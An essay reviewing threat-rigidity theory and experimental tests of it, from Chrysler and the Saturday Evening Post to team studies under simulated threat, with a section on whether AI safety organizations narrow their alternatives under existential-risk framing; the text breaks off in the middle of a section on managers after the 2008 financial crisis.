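# Threat-rigidity: whether organizations facing crisis narrow their alternatives, and whether AI safety organizations do

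## What counts as a threat, a crisis and a rigid response

Threat-rigidity is the hypothesis that people, groups and organizations that expect serious harm tend to take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on the responses they know best. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed it in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* after reviewing older research on individuals under stress, conformity in groups and organizations in crisis or decline. They collected no new data. Management researchers have since used the idea to explain why organizations so often respond to new dangers with familiar methods.

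One of their examples is the carmaker Chrysler. The oil crisis of the 1970s drove up the price of petrol and gave American drivers good reason to want smaller cars, but Chrysler kept building its largest and least fuel-efficient models in long production runs until "inventories overflowed", according to a passage from the 1981 article that McGrath (2023) quotes in *How a Threatening Situation can turn Leaders into A**holes*. The same passage mentions the Penn Central Railroad, which paid dividends until its cash was gone, and the *Saturday Evening Post*, which kept raising its price while its circulation fell. Staw and his co-authors added that Chrysler's long runs were efficient. Long runs spread the cost of setting up a factory over more cars, and the practice had presumably served the company well while petrol was cheap.

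Chrysler's unsold big cars are little evidence of threat-rigidity on their own. The company built big cars before the oil crisis too, and it would have ended up with the same unsold stock if it had simply been slow to change. The case counts as threat-rigidity only if the danger made Chrysler commit more strongly to those cars, or consider fewer alternatives, than it otherwise would have. Distinguishing threat-rigidity from slowness requires somewhat stricter definitions than those of everyday speech.

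### Threat and crisis

A threat is a situation in which a person, group or organization expects harm to its vital interests, such as a firm's solvency or the survival of an army's troops. The lexicon of the Managing Research Library, drawing on work by Dutton and Susan Jackson, describes the perception of threat as a deep sense of vulnerability in which the situation looks negative, loss looks likely, and events seem largely out of one's control. An organization can therefore be in grave danger without being under threat in this sense, because nobody there has noticed the danger, and it can also feel a threat that turns out to be imaginary.

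A crisis is narrower than a threat. The political scientist Charles Hermann, in a 1963 article reprinted in Boin's collection *Crisis Management* (2008), defined an organizational crisis as an event that threatens the organization's high-priority values (its most important goals), leaves little time to respond, and comes as a surprise. An event counts as a surprise only if the organization had no plan for it and had also failed to recognise that it could happen.

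By that standard, the *Saturday Evening Post*'s falling circulation threatened the magazine but probably never put it in a crisis, because a decline that lasts through several price rises is no longer a surprise. Chrysler's case is less clear, because the jump in petrol prices may have been sudden, but the company had time to build many cars before its stock grew too large.

Surprise is also the feature researchers agree on least. Hermann himself remarked that fewer definitions included it than included threat and short time. In a 1998 article in the same collection, Christine Pearson and Judith Clair reported that crises "sometimes" surprise an organization's members. They based their own definition on low probability, high impact, ambiguity about causes and a belief that decisions must come quickly. Shapiro and Gilbert's *Crisis Management* (1975), a review of over a hundred studies for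 American defence agencies, kept surprise and added uncertainty as a fourth feature. Hermann's definition would exclude any organization that has spent years anticipating the disaster it fears, while Pearson and Clair's might not.

Threat differs from risk and stress. Risk is the chance and size of a possible harm, and it exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. A factory with a corroded gas pipe runs a risk for years, but the threat begins when somebody expects the pipe to fail. Stress is a response, and two organizations facing the same threat can show quite different amounts of it. Hermann treated crisis as the stimulus and stress as one possible result, and he suggested observable signs of stress, such as overtime, more errors in routine tasks and less time for long-range projects.

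Of the conditions related to threat, time pressure is the hardest to separate from it, because time pressure also causes some narrowing on its own. Shapiro and Gilbert judged it well supported that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives, decide before they need to and choose wrongly more often. A team that looks at two options instead of six because it has ten minutes would do the same with little at stake. If a study compares hurried, frightened people with calm, unhurried ones, its results can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of hurry.

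Some early evidence that Hermann cites suggests that time pressure and danger can have opposing effects on how many people are involved in a decision. Interviews in one government department showed that officials consulted fewer people as time pressure rose, a relationship significant at the .02 level. The psychologist Dean Pruitt found that the more a problem endangered United States objectives, the more coordination it required and the higher the rank of the official who had to approve the response. These are correlations, and required coordination is only a rough measure of how many people were listened to, but they are a reason not to treat "crisis" as a single condition with uniform effects.

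### The three parts of a rigid response

Rigidity, in this literature, is a set of three observable changes.

Restriction of information means using fewer sources, considering fewer alternatives and relying more on existing beliefs. Hermann distinguished the number of channels through which information travels from the amount each carries, and noted that the number can fall even as each channel becomes overloaded. A director may, for example, receive three hundred messages in a day, all from the same two departments. The range of alternatives that one person considers can also shrink. One of Hermann's examples is an anthropologist who held a position of authority on a small Polynesian island during a run of disasters that threatened the islanders' survival. He later wrote that leaving the island was the obvious long-term solution, but it did not occur to him as a practical possibility until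 several days after the crisis.

Constriction of control, or centralization, means that decisions move to fewer people or to higher levels, often with more formal rules. Hermann called it "contraction of authority" and counted three forms: decisions move up the hierarchy, fewer people take part in them, whatever their rank, or the same few people have many more decisions to make. This can happen without anyone intending it. At the United States Patent Office, experienced staff with the power to decide applications were leaving while the backlog grew, so fewer people had more to decide, although nobody had ordered tighter control.

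The last part of a rigid response is reliance on the dominant response, meaning the best-learned or most habitual response to a kind of situation. Chrysler's long runs of large cars are the standard example. Recognising a dominant response requires knowing what the organization did before the threat, so a single snapshot of an organization in trouble is weak evidence.

Each part can occur without the other two. Suppose that hackers have knocked out a hospital's computer network:

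- The chief executive takes every decision herself, but she telephones each ward, calls in outside specialists and adopts a plan that the hospital has never tried. Control has narrowed; information and habit have not.
- The usual committee meets with its usual members and votes for something new, having read only the first report to arrive. Here only information has narrowed.
- The committee hears from everyone, compares six options at length and settles on paper charts, which the staff used for decades. That is habit, reached by a wide search among many people.

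Armies are a real example of the hospital chief executive's approach, keeping command central while information continues to flow. Hermann observed that military organizations, which must always be ready for crises, keep elaborate procedures for getting information back to commanders and have formalized informal talk as the oral briefing.

The parts can occur together and may reinforce one another, because a small group that has stopped listening has little reason to doubt its plan. Hermann's example is the French General Staff under Joseph Joffre in the first month of the First World War. As the Germans attacked, Joffre and his staff kept to the offensive strategy they had already chosen and neglected the field commanders who were trying to warn them that the Germans were about to envelop the French forces.

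A rigid response can be the right one. A fire crew at a burning house takes orders from one officer, keeps its radio traffic short and follows a well-practised drill. These are all three parts of a rigid response, and they work better than an open discussion on the pavement would. Shapiro and Gilbert similarly recommended that governments give crisis work to an established group following regular procedures. They also recommended procedures to correct the poor analysis of alternatives that they had found in crises. The two recommendations are compatible because a routine can require people to look for other options.

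The trouble starts when the drill was written for a different fire. Researchers who cite the 1981 article often leave this condition out. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, complain in a footnote that "threat-rigidity" has become a pejorative term, although Staw and his co-authors had argued that the effect might be functional. (Sutcliffe and Vogus have their own quarrel with the theory: they think its users too readily take narrowing for granted and overlook what an organization can do to prevent it.)

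### Three claims that need separate evidence

Talk of threat-rigidity tends to run together three claims:

- Threat causes organizations to narrow.
- Narrowing harms their results.
- A particular organization is narrowing because of a threat.

Testing whether threat causes narrowing requires comparing organizations, groups or people under threat with similar ones that are not, when both face the same time pressure. Case studies of disasters can't provide this comparison because they start with organizations that got into trouble and don't show how many unthreatened organizations were just as rigid.

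Whether narrowing does harm depends on how well the old response fits the new situation. Staw and colleagues expected a familiar response to work tolerably well when conditions change in small steps, and to make matters worse when they change so radically that past learning no longer applies. The older literature is somewhat selective, and a reader who knows only the destructive effects of crisis will overestimate the damage. Hermann noted that a crisis can also unite an organization and lead it to suitable innovations, but he limited his article to the destructive effects to keep it manageable.

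Threat can also harm decisions without making people rigid. In experiments reported in Laycock's thesis, people making decisions under threat took longer to improve and finished with lower scores. They were also less likely to stick to one choice and responded more to short-term rewards. If anything, they persisted too little. The experiments tested individuals on a laboratory task rather than organizations, but they show that bad decisions under threat are not in themselves evidence of rigidity.

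The claim that threat narrowed a particular organization's alternatives is the hardest to establish, and people make it the most casually. Even if threat generally has this effect, the organization may have narrowed for another reason. Chrysler's managers may have expected petrol to become cheap again, or found that retooling would take longer than the shortage was likely to last. Penn Central's board may have kept up the dividend to reassure lenders, which would be a calculated gamble rather than a habit. These explanations are conjectures, but anyone who cites the cases as examples of threat-rigidity needs evidence against them, such as minutes showing that managers discussed small cars freely before the shock and hardly at all after it.

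The general questions also remain unsettled after more than four decades of research. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found that studies using the theory often strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. They call for clearer work on which kinds of threat produce rigid responses and under what conditions, and for better methods of tracking the effects over time.

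### Why the question arises for AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations are the research groups, funders, evaluators (bodies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities) and AI laboratories that state the prevention of catastrophe from AI as a purpose. The laboratories, including Anthropic, also compete commercially, so they do some things for ordinary business reasons. Many of these organizations use existential-risk framing, which means they describe their work as preventing human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. For example, Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that he originated the campaign group ControlAI's plan to address "extinction risks from superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It is hard to name a more vital interest than human survival, and some observers have described behaviour that at least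 resembles narrowing. On the forum LessWrong, AnnaSalamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, wrote that various people had told her they were putting parts of their normal lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who lose patience with writing papers because they expect human-level AI soon, and a community that built its own channels for sharing knowledge. The LessWrong post *Have we already lost?* contends that by 2026 a single company, Anthropic, employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. All of these observations could have explanations other than threat. Transformer also reports that machine-learning researchers in general have largely left journals for preprint servers, and a rich company can hire good people whether or not they are afraid. The framing also doesn't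 produce one uniform mood. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an advocate at the campaign group PauseAI US argues against living in constant acute panic and for preparing to work over the long term. The cases of Chrysler and the French General Staff are not enough to show whether a catastrophe that people have expected for years affects an organization as a sudden emergency does.

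## How the threat-rigidity model works

In their 1981 article, Staw and colleagues tried to explain the cycles of behaviour that make an organization's trouble worse. They complained that earlier research had left these cycles out and mostly treated the behaviour of organizations in trouble as adaptation. They proposed one chain of cause and effect and applied it to individuals, groups and organizations in turn.

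*Threat Rigidity* (Martins, 2017) reproduces the chain as a diagram. A change in the environment creates a threat, which both restricts information and constricts control. Together these push the person, group or organization towards its dominant response. The threat shrinks if the response works, but otherwise it grows and sets off another round of narrowing.

Martins doubts that the loss of information and the tightening of control happen in parallel. He thinks information is lost first, and control then tightens to enforce the limits set by the narrower information. If lost information causes centralization, a board could keep decisions spread out just by keeping its sources of information open. That wouldn't be enough if the threat caused both effects directly.

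### Individuals

For individuals, the model starts with stress. Someone who expects harm becomes aroused, meaning alert and physically keyed up. Arousal narrows attention, and the person then relies on familiar expectations and actions.

*The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959) gives the classic account of the narrowing. A cue is any information in a person's surroundings that they could use. Easterbrook reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that as people's arousal rises, they use a smaller range of cues, concentrating on those central to the task and losing peripheral ones. He used this to explain why emotion improved performance in some experiments and harmed it in others. Performance improves when the task depends on central cues and suffers when it needs peripheral ones.

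A frightened driver following a lorry through heavy rain may react faster than a relaxed one to the lorry's brake lights, which are a central cue. But she is more likely to miss a peripheral cue, such as a roadside sign warning that the next bridge is closed. She will then keep assuming the bridge is open because it was open yesterday. Course notes on the 1981 article, *threat rigidity hypothesi* (2008), list much the same effects: threatened people rely on prior expectations, take in little new information, and fail to heed warnings or follow directions.

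Orehek (2009) ran eight studies and found that Easterbrook's conclusion, which psychologists have treated almost as a law, "needs to be seriously qualified". He drew on newer work in which arousal doesn't always narrow attention, but signals how urgent or important a person's current way of processing information is. On that view, arousal could presumably strengthen broad attention as well as narrow attention.

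Narrow attention doesn't by itself explain why people choose a habitual action. An older theory of learning, which the American psychologist Clark Hull developed in the 1940s, offers a reason. Hull held that the strength of a tendency to respond in a certain way is the product of two quantities:

response strength = drive × habit

Drive is the person's general level of motivation or arousal. Habit is how thoroughly the person has learned a response. Drive multiplies every habit by the same factor, so more drive widens the gap between a strong habit and a weak one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

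| | Drive = 1 | Drive = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Response with habit 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Response with habit 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap between them | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The gap triples, but the ratio between the two responses stays at 1.5, so whether arousal favours the dominant response depends on how strength turns into action. If people choose each response in proportion to its strength, they choose the stronger one 60% of the time at either level of drive, and arousal makes no difference. The prediction of rigidity depends on something like a different rule, in which the stronger response wins unless a random fluctuation overturns the gap, and the typical size of these fluctuations stays the same as drive rises. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the dominant response wins about 66% of the time when drive is 1 and about 88% when drive is 3.

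The same arithmetic explains why drills help. If training raises the weaker habit from 0.4 to 0.8, that response becomes dominant, leading by 2.4 to 1.8 at a drive of 3, and pressure now favours it. But the formula doesn't account for whether a response suits the situation, so pressure would favour a well-drilled mistake just as much.

Later psychologists found a single "drive" too crude. Humphreys and Revelle (1984), in *Personality, Motivation, and Performance*, replaced it with arousal and effort, which vary with a person's anxiety and other traits as well as with time pressure, incentives, the time of day and stimulant drugs. Hull's formula doesn't distinguish a person who is highly aroused but hardly trying from one who is calm but working hard.

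### Groups

In the 1981 model, a threat can either unite a group or divide it, depending on whom the group blames and whether it expects to win. People who cite the article tend to forget these conditions, even though they determine which outcome the model predicts.

When the members of a group blame an outside source and believe they can beat it, Staw and colleagues expected them to draw together, support their leader and press each other to agree. Ties within the group strengthen, and ties to other groups weaken. The group reaches agreement partly by ignoring solutions that don't fit and playing down the members who propose them, so its more dominant members gain influence. Nobody need intend any of this, and from inside it may feel like loyalty. (The authors noticed that all the cases behind Irving Janis's theory of groupthink involved an outside threat.)

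When members blame the threat on the group's own failings, or expect to lose, the model instead predicts that cohesion will fall, dissent will appear, the leader's position will become unstable and control will loosen.

If a city council plans to withdraw a small theatre company's grant, the actors' response to this same threat can differ depending on whom they blame and whether they expect to win an appeal. If they think the council is philistine and expect to win, they will probably rally behind the artistic director and be unsympathetic to anyone who suggests that the last three productions were poor. If they think the productions were poor, they will mostly discuss that, and the director may lose her job before the season ends. They may also turn on her if they blame the council but think the appeal is hopeless.

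The model's least convincing prediction is that control will loosen in a group that blames itself for a threat but is confident of putting things right. A team that has found its own error and knows how to fix it could just as easily pull together. A theory that treats either self-blame or expected failure as enough to reverse the effect needs evidence from groups where only one of them is present.

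The condition also makes the theory easy to defend after the fact, because a researcher can explain a group's unity by saying it must have blamed outsiders, or its division by saying it must have blamed itself. To avoid this, a study has to establish whom members blame and how likely they think they are to succeed before it examines their behavior. These beliefs can also change. A team may unite against a competitor at first but turn on its own leader after several defeats, so a researcher could find rigidity on one visit and the reverse a few months later.

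### Organizations

An organization threatened by scarce resources, stronger competition or a shrinking market can narrow the information it uses even when no individual is too frightened to think. If a furniture maker's largest customer cancels its orders, for example, the bank, the suppliers, the sales staff and the factory may all write to head office in the same week and overload its channels of communication. The managers may then ask for shorter reports, look only at the figures they already know how to read, and fill the gaps with what they remember from the last downturn.

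Control tightens at the same time. Decisions department heads used to make now seem to affect the firm's survival, so the directors make them instead, and new rules require forms and signatures for things people used to settle in conversation. These changes can make each other worse, since every new approval rule sends more documents to directors who already can't read everything they receive.

Threatened organizations also try to cut costs and work more efficiently. This is sensible when cash is short, but measures that make the firm safer can create a new threat for its employees. Amabile and Conti (1999), who used threat-rigidity theory to explain how layoffs change a workplace, cite earlier studies in which trust declined and fear increased in firms that were cutting staff.

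Penn Central and the *Saturday Evening Post*, two of the 1981 article's examples, only partly fit this account. Penn Central's dividends could be a dominant response, but paying cash to shareholders while under threat is the opposite of conserving resources, whatever the company may have been saving elsewhere. At best, the example supports the prediction about habit and counts against the prediction about economy.

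The *Post* is much better documented. In *The Natural Logic of Management Policy Making*, Hall (1983) analysed twenty years of figures from the magazine's owner, the Curtis Publishing Company. During the Second World War and the postwar boom, the company's main difficulty was getting enough paper and printing capacity, and Hall argues that this gave power to the people who ran production. Between 1940 and 1947, production costs rose from 48% to 53% of revenue, while spending on attracting readers fell from 30% to 23%. Curtis built a $40 million printing plant and acquired three paper mills and 262,000 acres of timberland.

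Readership stopped growing between 1948 and 1950, which Hall attributes to the very high subscription price. In 1950 the company raised promotion spending by 19%, "in what seemed to be a panic measure", but gained no readers. It did not really change course until after its president resigned. Promotion's share of revenue rose from 25% in 1948 to 41% in 1960, while production's fell from 55% to 48%.

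This history is hard to read as a simple case of rigidity. Staw and his co-authors presented the price as a stubborn response to falling circulation, but in Hall's account of the late 1940s, the price stopped circulation from growing. Staw and his co-authors may have meant later years. The company also responded to its lack of readers by moving money and power from the printers to the people who sold subscriptions. The president's resignation looks more like what the model predicts for groups whose members blame a threat on their own side, although Hall doesn't report whom anyone blamed.

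Hall also expects organizations to be most rigid in moderate trouble and to change most in the worst trouble, whereas Staw and his co-authors expected more threat to bring more rigidity, at least while people believed they could win. In Hall's account, when a policy fails without causing a crisis, managers will drop it if nothing important depends on it. If the policy is part of the core beliefs of the people in charge, they may blame bad luck or poor execution, or redouble their efforts. When a failure endangers the organization's survival, a new group takes over and brings its own beliefs.

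It's also possible that fear had little to do with the *Post*'s repeated mistakes. During the 1950s Curtis paid for its promotion campaigns by charging advertisers more. Advertisers then bought fewer pages and the magazine became thinner. Hall thinks each department worked from a simplified picture of cause and effect that left out feedback loops like this one. Managers might make the same error in good years. Hall had earlier built a computer simulation of a magazine publisher to trace the short- and long-run effects of changing subscription and advertising rates. A manager who sees only the short-run effects can keep raising prices without being afraid.

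The *Post* published its last issue in February 1969. EBSCO's *The Saturday Evening Post Publishes Its Final Issue* reports that Curtis had lost $62 million over the decade, and mentions growing competition from television. Holder's thesis on American family magazines adds rising costs, interest rates and inflation. With these pressures, the magazine might have failed even under flexible management.

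### Familiar and radically new threats

Staw and colleagues called the effect two-edged because they thought it increased both an organization's potential to survive and its potential to die. The outcome depends on how the organization's response affects the threat. Narrowing helps an organization carry out its habitual response quickly, which is an advantage against a familiar threat but speeds up the damage when the threat is radically new.

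A local newspaper that loses a fifth of its advertising in an ordinary recession can freeze hiring, print fewer pages and wait. Advertisers come back when the economy does, and the owners remember that this worked. If the advertisers have instead moved permanently to the internet, the same cuts produce a thinner paper for a shrinking readership, and each round gives more readers a reason to leave. The accounts may look much the same in both cases for the first few months.

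The owners therefore have to recognize which kind of threat they face, and narrowing makes this harder. An organization that focuses mainly on the most obvious signs will see that advertising has fallen, as it did last time, but may overlook that the advertisers who left are still in business. Martins says that one of the effects later writers added to the model is a reduced ability to tell what a threat consists of and how far it extends. If he is right, organizations under threat should tend to mistake new dangers for old ones.

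Martins goes further and argues that habitual responses to a crisis are entirely counterproductive. He reasons that crises necessarily differ from earlier threats, and that a problem an old solution could safely handle wouldn't be so threatening. This is too strong, because a hurricane can threaten a coastal town's survival for the fifth time in thirty years, and boarding the windows and driving inland is still a good response. If "crisis" means something that no known response fits, then known responses fail by definition, and the claim needs no empirical support.

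If narrowing rescues some organizations and ruins others, its average effect on performance could be close to zero even though its effect on each organization is large. A study that compares the average profits of rigid and flexible firms might therefore find no difference. To detect the effect, it would need to separate familiar threats from new ones, or check whether the results of rigid firms vary more.

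Proposals for reducing the harm mostly try to keep people sharing information while maintaining discipline. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper about designing systems for emergencies, recommends borrowing from high reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, and from crew resource management, which aviation developed to train aircrews to communicate better. In terms of Hull's formula, such training makes speaking up a strong habit, so pressure makes people more likely to do it.

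### Weak points in the model

The 1981 article is a review, so the evidence for its model is no stronger than the studies it draws on. The studies of individuals are experiments on people under stress, largely from the 1940s and 1950s. The group evidence comes from research on cohesion and conformity, and the organizational evidence comes from studies of crisis and retrenchment. None of these researchers set out to test threat-rigidity, which had not yet been named. Later studies tested it directly in teams and firms, with mixed results.

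The main terms also change meaning from one level to the next. In an experiment, a threat may be something that makes a volunteer anxious for half an hour, while for a firm it may be a market that shrinks over several years. "Control" changes even more. In an organization it means rank and rules, and in a group it means how much influence the dominant members have, but a single person has no hierarchy to centralize. Staw and his co-authors acknowledged that these literatures' notions of threat and control overlap but are not equivalent, and that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

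Martins finds a similar ambiguity in the "well-learned response". The article uses the phrase for both continuing a current practice and returning to an old one. Chrysler kept building large cars, while a hospital that goes back to paper charts after a cyberattack revives an old practice. A revival is much easier to detect because something visibly changes, but a young organization may have no old practice to revive. Martins cites a study by Muurlink and colleagues, covering only five cases, in which young small and medium-sized companies reacted to crises more flexibly when they had no earlier successes to fall back on.

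The model also starts with a change outside the organization, but some threats arise inside it. Martins credits Barnett and Pratt with distinguishing imminent threats, which an organization must deal with at once, from long-term ones, and with pointing out that past bad decisions can cause new crises. A threat that builds over years gives people time to collect information and argue, so there is less reason to expect communication channels to be overloaded or decisions to move to senior leaders.

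The model's boldest claim is that individuals, groups and organizations all respond to threat in the same way. According to Martins, Staw maintained in a later article that one could swap the words "individual" and "organization" in much of the literature with almost no loss of meaning. But an organization's attention isn't the sum of its members' attention. Ten frightened managers might each fix on a different danger, such as the bank, the unions or a competitor's new product, and together cover more ground than ten relaxed colleagues who all read the same weekly report. An organization's attention can also be narrow when its members are calm, if its procedures let only one kind of news reach the top.

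## Tests of the model in teams and firms

Restriction of information can occur without constriction of control, and vice versa, so a test of the model has to measure them separately. Gladstein and Reilly did so in 1985 with 24 groups in a management simulation called Tycoon. Threat restricted the groups' information processing, as Staw and colleagues had predicted, but did not centralize influence within the groups.

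Martins suggested that information shrinks first and control tightens afterwards, which could explain this result if the game ended before control tightened. Threat also may not reliably tighten control in small groups. The result is hard to interpret partly because "constriction of control" covers two changes in a leader's behaviour, giving more orders and listening less, and a leader can do one without the other. Later studies support the claim that leaders give more orders under threat considerably better than the claim that they listen less.

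### Whether threat restricts information

Management simulations such as Tycoon produce real teamwork, but researchers control little of what happens in them, a criticism Kamphuis (2010) makes in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*. He and his colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO built software that gives every team the same complicated scenario and logs what team members do.

In their first experiment, teams of three civilians planned how to evacuate a group of people from hostile territory. One member handled intelligence, another handled logistics, and the third led the team as operations officer. Each had knowledge that the others lacked. The teams kept receiving messages about rebels, blocked roads and broken vehicles, mixed with irrelevant ones such as greetings from home.

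The researchers told the threatened teams that the study was about teamwork at high altitude and seated them in a climate chamber. They said they might lower the oxygen to simulate a height of up to 6,000 metres, and a physician explained that this could cause headaches, vomiting and fainting. The oxygen level never changed. Thirteen teams worked under this threat and thirteen without it. Both groups had the same task, so workload is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

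The threatened teams did worse on all eight measures. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two sets of teams in standard deviations, and the *p*-values are approximate two-sided values calculated from Kamphuis's *t* statistics.

| Effect of threat | *d* | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer messages with relevant "hidden" information | 0.72 | .09 |
| Reported less overview of the situation | 1.03 | .02 |
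| Reported more control by the leader | 1.17 | .01 |
| Reported less participative leadership | 0.76 | .07 |
| Deliberated less in e-mails | 1.05 | .02 |
| Coordinated less | 0.90 | .04 |
| Gave each other less support | 0.71 | .09 |
| Made more errors in the plan | 2.06 | below .001 |

Kamphuis reported all eight differences as significant, but his *p*-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests seem fairer, because some earlier researchers had found that threat had the opposite effect on control. With two-sided tests, three of the eight results miss the usual .05 threshold. One of the three is the number of hidden messages opened, which is the most direct measure of restricted information because it records what people did. The remaining evidence for restriction is the teams' own impression that they had less overview.

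The errors are a much stronger result, but they don't show which mechanism caused them. Poor coordination could ruin an evacuation plan even if everyone read every message. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* (Rempel and Fisher, 1997) also found that large increases in perceived threat were associated with worse problem solving, but that result doesn't identify the mechanism either.

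Kamphuis uses an ambush in Iraq to illustrate how both mechanisms might look in the field. A company's commanders believed they faced a small hit-and-run attack and fitted conflicting reports into that belief. They ordered a reaction force to drive straight into what was actually a large ambush and turned down valuable help from their battalion. Kamphuis reads the refusal as a drive to stay in control. But there is no other case to compare this ambush with, and commanders can misjudge the size of an attack without being under much threat themselves.

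A second experiment, in which 174 Dutch officer cadets in 58 teams worked on a similar evacuation, suggests that training can prevent some of the damage. Some teams first had a guided discussion of who knew what and how to combine their knowledge. Threat harmed coordination, monitoring of one another's performance and shared awareness of who knew what, but only in the teams without this training. This is evidence against the idea that threat narrows attention regardless of preparation.

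Restriction of information takes longer to develop in a company and is harder to observe. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, followed an American electronics company with more than 30,000 employees through a round of layoffs. Their baseline was a survey of 455 employees they had conducted for another study in January 1993, about four months before the chairman announced a workforce cut of 12% to 15%. They then surveyed three new samples in July 1994, December 1994 and May 1995, for a total of 754 people.

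Employees rated the creativity of their work and their unit from 1 to 4. The average fell from 2.73 before the announcement to 2.35 in the middle of the layoffs, and had recovered only to 2.54 five months after they ended. Productivity ratings fell by less and returned almost to their old level. Company records give some support to the reported drop in creativity. Invention disclosures, which are employees' reports of new inventions to the company, fell by 24% while the workforce shrank by 15%, so disclosures per person fell by roughly a tenth.

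Two other scales in the survey come close to the model's mechanisms. "Organizational encouragement", which partly measures whether ideas flow actively through the company, fell from 2.58 to 2.24, more than half a standard deviation. "Freedom", which measures how far people control their own work, fell from 2.93 to 2.76, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and was back above its starting point by May 1995. So the scale closer to information fell further and stayed down longer than the one closer to control. The match is only rough, because encouragement also covers rewards and the fair judgement of ideas. Amabile and Conti left the theory's specific predictions for others to test.

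The most useful result for threat-rigidity may be that employees who anticipated more cuts in their own department rated creativity lower, while cuts that had already happened there predicted little. This would be expected if the harm came from threat and not from the loss itself. But broken-up work groups also predicted lower creativity, and people who have lost half their colleagues may produce fewer ideas for reasons other than fear. The measures of downsizing together explained only about 4% of the variation in creativity. The samples also contained different people, and the most inventive employees could have been the first to find jobs elsewhere.

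Layoffs could make a company more rigid by changing who works there. In *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues examine how employees' creativity affects whether they keep their jobs in a downsizing. They distinguish incremental creativity (small improvements on current practice) from radical creativity (departures from it). Their post hoc analyses suggest that managers' preferences about creativity can influence how they rate the performance of incrementally creative employees during a threatening event. If managers then keep the people whose ideas they find comfortable, the company's range of ideas will shrink even though no employee thinks more narrowly than before. This is conjecture, but researchers surveying the remaining employees could easily mistake such a change for a psychological effect.

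### Whether threat centralizes control

The belief that emergencies concentrate power is much older than the 1981 model. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, cite J. O. Hertzler, who found in 1940 that a period of stress or emergency had preceded practically every dictatorship he examined, from Caesar's to Napoleon's. But Hertzler studied only dictatorships, so he left out emergencies that did not lead to one.

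Researchers disagree about how generally governments centralize authority in a crisis. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) re-examined the "centralization thesis" and argued that centralization is only one of several ways governments respond. Authority can also move down to officials on the scene, who may have to act before anyone senior can decide.

Driskell and Salas review older studies of small groups, which were just as divided. In one set of simulated landings, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer failed to take over. This is evidence that subordinates defer, but not that captains refuse to listen. E. Paul Torrance observed that members of military teams deferred more under stress, while their leaders felt more need to ask for others' judgement. John Lanzetta found that stress made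 four-person groups seek more opinions and compete less over leadership.

Driskell and Salas tested these two accounts against each other with 78 male students at a United States Navy technical school. Each student met his partner over what he thought was closed-circuit television. The experimenters introduced the partner, a man named Webster, to some students as a lieutenant, who outranked them, and to others as a seaman, whom they outranked.

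The pair then viewed 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern contained more white. On each slide the student made an initial choice, saw Webster's, and then gave a final answer. The experimenters arranged for Webster to disagree on most of the slides and counted how often the student kept his initial choice.

Students in the stress condition expected a small amount of tear gas to enter the room while they worked, and the room had warning signs and exhaust vents to make this believable. The experimenters never released any gas. They also told these students that only their own final score would count for the team. The table shows the share of disagreements in which students kept their own choice.

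| | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Student of lower rank than his partner | .570 | .411 |
| Student of higher rank than his partner | .733 | .595 |

If threat centralized control, stress should have made the lower-ranking students give way more and the higher-ranking ones less. Both gave way more, by similar amounts, with no sign that the effect of stress depended on rank (*p* = .79). Under stress, higher-ranking students were about as willing to change their minds as lower-ranking students were in normal conditions. Rank still mattered, and the gap between the two groups was .163 without stress and .184 with it, so the hierarchy neither flattened nor became clearly steeper.

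There are good reasons to doubt that this result would carry over to a cockpit or a boardroom. The partner was on tape, so he couldn't argue, give reasons or hold anything back, and "listening" to him meant only swapping one's own answer for his. The task also had no right answer, and the experimenters had chosen slides on which people split about evenly, so the student had little reason to insist on his own view. A captain who has made the same approach hundreds of times has much more reason to ignore a junior officer, whether or not the captain is right.

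The stress condition also combined fear of the gas with extra responsibility for the score. Driskell and Salas acknowledge that students may have taken their partner's advice to share that responsibility, in which case the result would be weak evidence about physical threat. They also suggest that group size could matter. In a pair, the partner is the only source of information about the task, whereas the head of a large organization can shut out most of its members and still consult a few trusted people.

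Kamphuis's teams had three live members and a task they could do well or badly. Members of threatened teams reported that their leaders exerted more control, and the members deliberated less. Both results hold with two-sided tests. The drop in participative leadership, which is closest to what Driskell and Salas measured, is weaker. The two experiments may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A leader who has to coordinate two colleagues and work with scattered information could give more instructions and still accept corrections.

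In the 1981 model, Staw and colleagues expected a threat to shrink when the response worked and to grow when it failed. Neither experiment reproduces this important part of the model, because the teams could not reduce the tear gas or thin air by performing well. Driskell and Salas call such conditions ambient stress. In an aircraft emergency, by contrast, the danger ends if the crew deals with it.

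### Managers after the 2008 financial crisis

The largest test used a real threat, the financial crisis. *Tightening the leash after a threat* (Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis, 2019) compared ratings of managers from 2007, before the crisis, with ratings from 2009, after it. The data covered more than 20,000 managers in 980 organizations and 36 countries. A consulting firm collected the ratings before a management training programme by asking subordinates, about five per manager, to describe their boss.

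Five questions measured directive leadership, for example whether the manager supervises employees very closely, makes most decisions for them and expects them to follow instructions precisely. Five others measured participative leadership, including how much input the manager seeks before deciding.

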